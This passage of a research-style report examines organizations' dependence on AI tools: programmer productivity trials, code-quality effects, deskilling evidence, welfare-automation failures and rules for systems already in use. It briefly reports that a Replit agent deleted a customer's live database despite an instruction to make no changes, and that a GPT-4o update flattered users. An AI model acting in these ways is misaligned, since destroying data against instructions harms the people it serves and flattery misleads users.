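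The programmers were careful with the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code. In the screen recordings that Becker and colleagues analysed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They also knew their projects so well that the AI could add little, and it lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd line of code had to stay.

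An earlier trial at Google had the opposite result. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024) gave 96 engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, though with a wide confidence interval. The two results are compatible, because METR's programmers knew their code unusually well. Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to less familiar code or later AI models.

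After the experiment, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor. Some had found the work less tiring with AI, which is a sensible reason to keep a slower tool, though an employer who pays by the hour may object to the extra time.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a larger experiment, in which 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first experiment, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that recruitment had become harder because more programmers were unwilling to do half their work without AI. Of the participants it surveyed, 30% to 50% had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One person completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

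METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably explains some of the reluctance.

| Participants | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 of the same programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates are compatible with no effect, and both probably understate the benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20% overall. If the programmer keeps those four tasks out of the experiment, the experiment will show no saving.

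A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives some support to this explanation. It estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted a substantial saving. The programmers could apparently tell which tasks AI would help with, even if they overestimated how much.

METR thinks programmers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than they had a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. It also had trouble measuring the time participants spent on a task, because some worked on something else while an agent finished it.

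When people won't work without a tool, researchers have no comparison group to show whether it helps. The hospitals that compared two versions of Epic's sepsis model had a similar problem, because they couldn't turn off the alerts for the test.

### Later evidence on speed

In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth the effort before, such as building an interactive dashboard that adds little to a project.

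Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew how badly programmers had misjudged their speed in 2025, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. The cost of a month without the tools is a good test of dependence, and this question comes close to measuring it. But nobody had to pay, METR used a language model to estimate the salaries, and the answers leave out most of the loss to employers.

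Epoch AI, a research group, examined contributions by 41 programmers to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three language models estimate how long each change would have taken without AI. By these estimates, on 8% of the days when these programmers contributed in the second quarter of 2026, they produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier.

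That is good evidence that some programmers now produce more code than they could by hand. It gives only an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI they would have built less or something simpler. The 41 also work on an AI coding product, so they are hardly typical.

### What happens to the code

An organization can stop using a coding assistant immediately, but it keeps all the code the assistant has written. If that code is hard to maintain, the extra work continues after the assistant is gone.

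*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. It dated each adoption from when a Cursor settings file first appeared and compared how the two groups changed afterwards. For example, if automated warnings rose from 100 to 143 in the projects with Cursor and from 100 to 110 in the others, this method would attribute a 30% rise to Cursor, because 143 ÷ 110 = 1.3.

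| Measure | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added per month | +29% |
| Automated warnings of possible faults | +30% |
| Complexity, or how hard the code is to follow | +42% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7%, which could be chance |

Projects added three to five times as much code in the first month. The gain in speed had disappeared after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

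He and colleagues found that code complexity and warnings slowed later work. By their estimates, however, complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel Cursor's whole effect on speed, and it rose by only 42%. They think many programmers probably also got frustrated with Cursor and used it less, which would help explain why the gain didn't last. Volunteers can easily cut back in this way, but employees may have to keep using a tool that their company has chosen.

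After He and colleagues accounted for project size, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, though complexity was still about 9% higher. The extra warnings therefore don't show that AI writes worse code line for line, and much of the added debt came from having more code. A team still has to maintain that extra code, even if it has no more reviewers than before.

Greater complexity could create dependence if programmers need an AI to explain or change code they can no longer follow. The study did not test this. It also covers tools from 2024 and 2025, and some projects without Cursor may have used other assistants.

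*Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 sources and found that language models often add to familiar kinds of technical debt, such as poor design and missing documentation. It also describes "fast-integration debt", which builds up when teams accept generated code faster than they can review it. But 73 of the sources were blogs, industry reports and other non-academic material, so the review is better evidence of what worries programmers than of how often the problems occur. It found no standard test for this kind of debt.

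The evidence on whether AI assistants increase code duplication is mixed. Ehsani and colleagues cite an analysis by the software company GitClear of 211 million lines of code written between 2020 and 2024, which found more copied code and a sharp fall in reuse. He and colleagues found no clear increase in duplication after projects adopted Cursor. GitClear's figures cover a period when many other things changed, so they are weaker evidence of AI's effect.

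### Failures in live systems

In the best-known failure, in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to make no changes. Replit apologized and began separating test databases from live ones. Tighter limits on what the agent could do probably would have prevented the deletion. Better code review would not have, because the agent's own action caused the failure, not faulty code that had passed a review.

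Failures caused by AI-written code are harder to identify. Ehsani and colleagues describe a change, written with Copilot and submitted to a popular open-source project, that referred to nonexistent files and overrode settings unsafely. Such a fault may be obvious during review. But if it gets through and breaks something a year later, several people may have edited the same lines by then, and a person will have approved the original change.

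To interpret a count of failures, companies would also need to know what share of all changes AI wrote. If a company traces 60 of its last 100 failures to AI-written changes, but AI wrote 60% of all its changes, the AI-written ones failed no more often than the others. Companies would therefore have to record which changes AI wrote. Some tools make this easy. For example, METR mentions a statistic that lists Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the author of about 4% of the changes that programmers save on GitHub.

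### Is it irrational to use a tool one distrusts?

Using AI while distrusting it can be sensible, because people who expect errors look for them. Suppose an accepted suggestion saves a programmer ten minutes and a rejected one saves nothing. If the programmer accepts 44% of suggestions, the average saving is 4.4 minutes per suggestion, before checking time. If each suggestion takes three minutes to check, the programmer gains an average of 1.4 minutes, despite rejecting most of them. If checking takes six minutes, the programmer loses an average of 1.6 minutes.

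Checking often takes longer than people would like. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% of respondents asked about their frustrations complained of answers that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said debugging AI-written code took more time.

Many programmers restrict what AI may do. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 people that April, found that 63% rarely or never let agents run without supervision and that 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to systems. In the October survey, 67% of those who developed with AI used it to write code in areas they knew well, while only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Familiar code is easier to check, though METR's first experiment suggests that AI saves less time on it.

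This evidence suggests that programmers use the tools sensibly rather than depend on them blindly, but the surveys rely on self-reports. METR's first experiment also shows that careful checking isn't enough. Its programmers rejected most of the AI's suggestions but still believed, wrongly, that the tool was saving them time. Asking programmers whether they trust the output wouldn't reveal that mistake.

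Better data could separate the two explanations. Researchers could measure how long each programmer spends reviewing AI-written changes and how many faults they miss, then compare both with the same measures for code written by hand. Sensible users should check more when a fault would do more harm, and stop using a tool on tasks where it slows them down. If they keep using it on those tasks after seeing their own times, and don't find the work easier or better in some other way, habit or dependence is the more likely explanation.

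As another test, METR suggests asking people what payment they would accept to give up their AI tools for a month, then taking the tools away from some of them. Asking employers the same question would capture losses that employees don't bear. Researchers could also track the work week by week to see whether it recovered as people got used to working without them. A quick recovery would mean that the tools had mainly been a convenience, while a slow one could mean that programmers had lost some of their skill at working without AI.

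## Losing the staff and skills to work without the system, 2013 to 2026

An organization can stop using a component only if somebody can still do the work without it. It loses that ability when the people who did the work leave, and can lose it even if they stay, because they get out of practice.

### Michigan's unemployment agency

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using an automated system called MiDAS. Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that the agency wanted it to replace a mainframe about 30 years old and eliminate the need for more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. MiDAS applied fixed rules written by people rather than using machine learning. But staff cuts remove the people who could do the work if the system failed, whatever kind of software it uses.

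By mid-2015 MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). State reviewers later re-examined some of these cases and judged 93% of the findings wrong. The Associated Press (2017) reported that this rate covers findings the computer made between October 2013 and early August 2015. According to Charette, a wider review in 2017 found that 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but the 44% error rate suggests that involving staff was far from enough to make the findings reliable.

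Proper checks would probably have needed only a fraction of the lost jobs. The agency accused about 2,400 people a month. If each check took three hours and an employee could spend 150 hours a month on them, about 50 people could have checked every accusation.

Claimants sued in 2015, and the state agreed to reforms in 2017 and settled the claimants' lawsuit for $20 million in autumn 2022. MiDAS stayed in service after the settlement. Bridge Michigan reported that the state had chosen Deloitte for a $78 million replacement, which would take two years to install once the contract was final. In December 2023, staff were still working out what the new system had to do, according to Michigan UIA (2023), the agency's response to a fraud audit.

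The job cuts can't explain all of this delay. MiDAS processed every unemployment claim, so the agency needed a system like it just to pay benefits. In 2015 the agency could restrict MiDAS by ending the automated accusations, without withdrawing the whole system.

### Savings that a government had already counted

Australia's government came to depend on a faulty system in another way, by counting on its savings. In May 2015 it adopted a budget package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by recovering overpaid welfare benefits, according to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023). The recovery scheme, which became known as Robodebt, also relied on a fixed calculation, which spread a person's income for the year evenly across its fortnights. Someone who earned A$13,000 between January and June, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$500 a fortnight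 while on benefits.

Cancelling Robodebt would have left a gap in the budget, even if the savings were never going to arrive. The department that ran the scheme only delivered services and had no other way to meet demands for savings, according to ANU's *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt*. The public was criticizing the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

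The savings expected from Robodebt, which were part of the government's reason for keeping it, grew to A$4.7 billion. AAP reported that the scheme delivered A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. In 2020 the government also agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims.

### Companies that brought people back

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its staff cuts within weeks, before they could do much damage and while it still knew which workers to ask back. In July 2025 it announced that a voice bot would replace 45 customer-service jobs, Information Age reported. On August 21 it apologized and said the jobs were not redundant, according to the Cootamundra Herald. The bank had claimed that the bot reduced calls. The workers' union said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, according to TechRadar's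 *Now that's an embarassing U-turn*.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a more famous but weaker example. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality" and that customers should always be able to reach a person. But Klarna's recruitment drive had so far brought in two freelance agents, according to *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025), and a spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first". That November, Siemiatkowski said the AI was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive.

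Klarna shrank from about 5,527 employees in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025, mainly by not replacing people who left, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*. But it kept a human fallback in customer service. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* mentions "the few thousand human agents" to whom Klarna still outsourced work.

Ford's case is more worrying because the company needed experience that takes years to acquire. In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools fell short, according to KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*. Ford kept the tools and credits them with part of its improvement in quality.

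Nobody knows how common such reversals are, partly because companies don't like to publicize them. In some surveys, about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some or regretted the decision, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026). Gartner (2026), a consultancy, predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different titles. It also said that most recent cuts were partly due to the wider economy, so some of the rehiring may follow a recovery in business rather than a failure of AI.

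### Why people lose skills they no longer use

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how people can lose the ability to do a job while they still hold it. She wrote about operators in factories and chemical plants, whose work had changed from controlling a process to watching a computer control it.

The operator's remaining task was to take over when something went wrong. But people get worse at skills they don't use, so an expert operator may have become a beginner by the time the computer fails. The operator also needs more skill than usual at that moment, because the situation is unusual. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant had learned to do the work by hand. Their successors would not have, so a company could rely for years on manual skills that its new operators were not learning.

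Lisanne Bainbridge concluded in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that the most successful automation might need the most spending on training, since operators would so rarely have to step in. By the same reasoning, a coding assistant that is right 99% of the time may damage programmers' skills more than one whose suggestions they usually reject, because rejecting suggestions keeps them in practice. Programmers who use the more accurate assistant will be less prepared for the errors it still makes.

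### Colonoscopy with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software before and after four Polish centres introduced it.

The study, described in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), compared the three months before the AI arrived with the three months after. In that time 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences they had recorded.

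*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects several of the critics' objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, although a real loss of skill should have reduced them too. Advanced growths are uncommon, however, and a study of this size could easily miss a fall in their detection, which weakens the last objection. Still, a comparison of two three-month periods can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes.

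A Norwegian trial followed the same doctors before, during and after their use of AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors and measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
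| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did their unassisted colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary and disappear after a hospital withdraws the software.

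But the Norwegian trial is too small to settle the question. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. The figures after removal also average over many months, which could hide a drop in the first few weeks. Other evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline after the software arrived. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with AI later did better on their own, though the study had only six doctors.

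Even if the Polish result is right, a hospital might still find more adenomas with AI than it did before. In two randomized trials that Sánchez describes, AI raised detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If detection without AI fell by 6 points, the hospital would still find more adenomas overall as long as it used AI for more than about 40% of patients, or 30% with the larger gain. If experienced doctors gain nothing from AI, as in Norway, there would be no gain to offset the loss.

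### Programmers learning something new

Many programmers in METR's second experiment were unwilling to work without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers also learn less when they work with AI. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the full answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

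The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. It was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people need most when checking an AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, though that difference could be chance. Everyone in that group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

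Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, close to the average for the group without AI. These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have scored higher anyway.

The experiment measured whether people failed to gain a skill, not whether they lost one they already had. Failing to gain skills may be the bigger problem for an employer, because it produces Bainbridge's second generation of operators. But participants took the quiz right after the tasks, and no one knows whether the gap would last through months of work with the same code.

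In the first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin then warned participants more strictly, but about 25% still used it.

### Newer experiments on working without help

Larger experiments have since found that people do worse when AI help is removed, even if they had it for only a few minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people. In the first, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who never had it.

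That gap was probably overstated, because the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and a person who couldn't do fractions could pass this test by copying the AI. When they repeated the trial with a test before the AI was available, the scores were 71% and 77%. People who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints.

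People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. The people with AI had missed practice on 11 problems, and some may have lost patience with doing the work themselves. They also earned the same regardless of how well they did, so employees with more at stake might try harder.

Ease of access may matter too. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. By contrast, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial in which a tutor designed to guide school pupils largely avoided the harm that an unrestricted assistant did to their mathematics, and another study that detected no later loss of skill. Together, the experiments make a good case that copying answers prevents learning, but they provide little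 evidence that experts lose skills they have had for years.

### What it costs to stay in practice

The obvious remedy is to do some of the work without the component. The invented office handles 1,000 cases a month and gains $3 per case from its component, so handling 5% of cases by hand would cost it $150 a month, or $1,800 a year. Suppose this practice would cut the extra cost of losing the component from $15,000 a month to $5,000. The office would then save $40,000 in a four-month outage, so the practice pays for itself if the chance of such an outage is above 4.5% a year.

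Practicing manual work preserves skills only in the staff who remain. If an office needs seven people to do everything by hand and has kept two, it will fall far behind however skilled they are. But a fallback doesn't have to work as well as the tool it replaces. When some Pentagon staff lost access to Claude in 2026, they went back to spreadsheets.

In medicine, some of the harm from turning off AI would fall on patients. Judging by the two randomized trials, a hospital that turned off its colonoscopy AI for 100 patients a year would miss adenomas in about 9 to 14 of them. Most of the extra growths that AI finds are small, and turning it off might make almost no difference for experienced doctors like those in Norway. A Swedish-style breast-screening programme that examined 1,000 women without AI would find about 1.4 fewer cancers and need more of its radiologists' time.

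It is also unclear how much practice is enough to maintain a skill. The Polish doctors were each still doing about 11 colonoscopies a month without AI when their detection rate fell. If the AI caused that fall, that much practice did not prevent it. Changing how people use the tool might help more. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback prompting people to think about how they used an assistant led them to hand less of the work to it.

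Aviation is the clearest example of a field that requires people to practise working without automation. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. Since March 2019 it has required airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in simulators, such as flying without reliable airspeed readings. Simulator training poses no risk to passengers, but, as Bainbridge noted, it can only cover failures that somebody has thought of.

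Sánchez proposes regular audits of doctors' unassisted skill, but says the idea still needs testing. Programming contests that ban AI already work somewhat like such an audit. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site that doesn't enforce limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records had stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those who appeared on the team lists of two international contests. The contests probably selected people who had used AI to learn rather than to avoid learning. An employer who saw only work done with AI could not tell these two groups apart, but could do so by occasionally asking them to work without it.

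## Rules and recalls that met systems already in use, 2021 to 2026

An organization that practices working without an AI component can still withdraw it, but someone has to order the withdrawal. Regulators can do so when the organization won't, though their rules often come after the system is already in use. They must then decide whether to make the owner stop using the system, allow more time or grant an exemption.

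### Two deadlines for American agencies

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-24-10. It required agencies to adopt safeguards, such as an independent evaluation, for any AI that could affect people's rights or safety. After December 1, 2024, agencies had to stop using any system that lacked these safeguards, unless they had an extension of up to a year or had waived a particular requirement.

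By December 16, agencies had reported 227 uses of AI that needed the safeguards, and 206 of these, or 91%, had received extensions, according to the federal CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. For each extension, OMB considered the agency's reasons, its plans to limit the risk, and whether switching off the AI would interrupt critical government services. Dependence on the AI was therefore an official reason for allowing more time, but OMB didn't say how many extensions were based on it.

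Many of these systems already had some safeguards. *AI in Action*, a government summary of the same inventory, reports that agencies had finished impact assessments for more than 80% of the 227 uses. Only 21 uses had no extension, so at least 160 of the uses with an extension must already have been assessed.

The council did not publish how many uses agencies had stopped or how many requirements they had waived, and its figures were early. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts a larger total of 351 uses in the 2024 inventory that could affect rights or safety. The 206 extensions cover at least 59% of those uses.

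The new administration's OMB director replaced the memorandum before those extensions ran out. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) gave agencies another 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document their safeguards or "safely discontinue" the AI. An agency could therefore run a system without all the safeguards for 16 months past the original deadline.

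M-25-21 also changed which systems must meet its requirements. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. The old test also covered AI that significantly influenced a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on the earlier policies, said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it can be hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis when a person makes the final decision.

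Brookings could match 207 of the uses flagged in 2024 with entries in the 2025 inventory. Agencies kept 175 in the stricter category and took 32 out, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. For more than half of those 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Some of these judgements may be right, but they freed the agencies from having to add safeguards, without any change to the systems.

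An agency can also waive a safeguard that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", so an agency that depends heavily on a system can cite that dependence as a reason to keep using it without the safeguard. The agency's chief AI officer must justify each waiver in writing, renew it every year and report it to OMB.

### How many uses did agencies stop?

Few agencies reported stopping any AI use. The April 2026 figures in the table combine the agency updates in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* with a later update from the Department of Homeland Security.

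| | December 2024 deadline | April 2026 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that needed safeguards | 227 | 445 |
| Uses with an extension | 206 | No figure |
| Uses with a waiver | No figure | 1 |
| Retired or moved back to an earlier stage | No figure | 9 |
| Relabelled as not high-impact | No figure | At least 5 |

Agencies retired or moved back nine of the 445 uses, or 2%. Four were at the Department of Veterans Affairs, four at Homeland Security and one at the State Department. The true number may be higher, because NASA said it had removed uses that didn't comply but didn't say how many, and the Justice Department, with 114 high-impact uses, had published no update when FedScoop checked in April. The rule may also have caused fewer than nine of the known removals, because agencies retire software for many reasons.

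*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of OMB's data, counts 314 retired uses among the 3,611 in the 2025 inventory. These include experiments that never went into service, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) defines a retired use as one from the previous year's inventory whose development or use has since stopped. Agencies had also begun to publish their inventories in January, before the deadline.

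The only waiver was for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department did not classify as high-impact. Agencies could avoid the safeguards more easily by relabelling systems, as the Energy Department did with two uses of Microsoft's Copilot and the Environmental Protection Agency did with a records system.

Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the department, moved its licence-plate tool from deployment back to a pilot. M-25-21 exempts pilots of limited scale and duration, but the tool had been in operation since September 2025. ICE gave no reason for the change and deleted the entries about safeguards.

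ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which rated from one to five how likely a person was to disappear while awaiting an immigration decision. It had used the score since February 2019, so an agency can drop a system even after seven years of use. ICE didn't explain why it retired the score. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at Brookings, guessed that it hadn't helped as intended. If so, ICE may have lost little by dropping it.

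These figures don't measure how much of the delay came from dependence. Agencies had only eight months to meet the first deadline, and then a new administration changed the terms. A 43-day government shutdown also delayed the 2025 inventories. Missing paperwork also explains some of the apparent failures. Brookings found that over 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information, but Veterans Affairs later filled in the entries for all 90 of its own. OMB could separate the causes by publishing whether each system given an extension was already in service and what would have stopped without it.

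Agencies have continued to gain room for exceptions. Alder (2026) reports in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* that the government's personnel office now thinks AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the policy, even its bans on particular uses. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but critics told Wilkinson that an official could easily argue around that condition.

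### Europe's exemption for existing systems

The European Union's AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, education and migration. Article 111 exempts most high-risk systems that are on the market before those duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design stays the same. The Act's outright bans apply to both old and new systems.

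The exemption also covers units sold after the duties begin. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, a supplier that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before then can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties, as long as the design doesn't change.

The amendment also postponed the duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the duties would have begun. They now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws.

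The Union also exempted more systems when it moved the start date. *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives both the old and new wording. The old text exempted systems launched before August 2, 2026, while the new one exempts those launched before the duties begin. Under the old text, a company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 would have had to comply immediately. Now it doesn't have to comply until it significantly changes the tool's design, which may never happen. The 2030 date for public authorities did not move.

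Existing use explains the exemption, but probably not the postponement. The European Union blamed the delay on late technical standards and on countries that had been slow to set up their regulators. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the European Commission had first proposed to start the duties only after it confirmed that the standards and other compliance tools were ready. The Parliament and the governments preferred fixed dates. The official reasons may leave out lobbying, but late standards make compliance harder for new and old systems, and the postponement covers both.

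A smaller delay in the same law does depend on existing use. Suppliers must mark AI-generated pictures, sound and text so that software can detect them. Only suppliers whose generators were on sale before August 2, 2026 got four more months to adapt "without disrupting the market".

The exemption could discourage a supplier from repairing a model it knows to be faulty. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects some applicants, and a redesign would cost €100,000 and bring in €150,000 of extra sales. The supplier would gain €50,000 by fixing the tool. But if the redesign counts as a significant change and complying with the Act costs another €200,000, the supplier would lose €150,000. A minor repair wouldn't end the exemption, and the supplier may still have to act under other laws, such as anti-discrimination law.

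There is a reasonable case for some exemption. A supplier may have gone out of business or refuse to pay for new tests of an old product. Without an exemption, a company that uses the product could lose a system that works well and have nothing to replace it. A final date like the one for public authorities would give the company time to find a replacement without exempting the old system forever.

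### Rite Aid and orders to delete models

In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. Rite Aid had used it in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to alert staff when a suspected shoplifter came in.

According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid's facial recognition system produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period it generated over 900 alerts in more than 130 stores, from New York to Seattle, all identifying customers as the same person. Staff followed customers, searched them or told them to leave because of false matches, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC said that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, even though its contract with one supplier expressly excluded any guarantee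 of accuracy. It also said that Rite Aid had not tracked how often the alerts were wrong.

Rite Aid stopped using the system in 2020, more than three years before the ban, so the case doesn't show that a regulator can force out a system a company depends on. The ban did stop Rite Aid from bringing it back. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms made from them, and tell other firms that had received the images to do the same.

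The FTC had ordered companies to delete models before, but because of how they had obtained or used data rather than how often the models were wrong. In 2021 it reached a settlement with Everalbum, whose photo app had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. In 2022 it acted with the Justice Department against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data without proper consent. Both companies had to delete models built with the data.

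An order to delete a model goes further than an order to erase the data it was trained on, because a company that kept the model would keep much of the data's benefit. But deletion can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. If a supplier had to delete a model that 50 hospitals used, all 50 would need a replacement, so a judge or regulator might hesitate to order it.

### Two reversals by OpenAI

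In 2025, OpenAI reversed two decisions about its model GPT-4o. On April 25 it updated the model, then the default in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that it had released the update because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. It began restoring the previous version on April 28 and finished about a day later.

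On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT after 15 months of use. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave flattering replies to less than 6% of test prompts designed to invite flattery, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. Many users wanted GPT-4o back anyway. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would be able to use it again, and the company restored it for them within days. Altman said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models "that users depended on in their workflows".

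The contrast fits Collingridge's argument that a technology gets harder to control as people come to rely on it. Users had three days to get used to the April update and over a year to get used to GPT-4o. But both reversals restored a model people already knew, so they may show only that people dislike sudden changes. The April update was also worse by OpenAI's own account, so few people had reason to defend it.

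Consumers depend on a model much as organizations do when they have built something around its habits, such as a set of prompts for their work. Switching then takes work, and the new model may get things wrong that the old one got right. But much of the protest was about personality. Some people missed GPT-4o's warmth or thought of it as a friend, and retraining or new software could not repair that loss, though it was real to them.

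Most consumers also have much less to rebuild than an organization does, because they don't have to rehire staff and other people's software seldom depends on their chatbot. Firms that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API kept access to it that August, so the protest is not evidence of how they would have coped without it.

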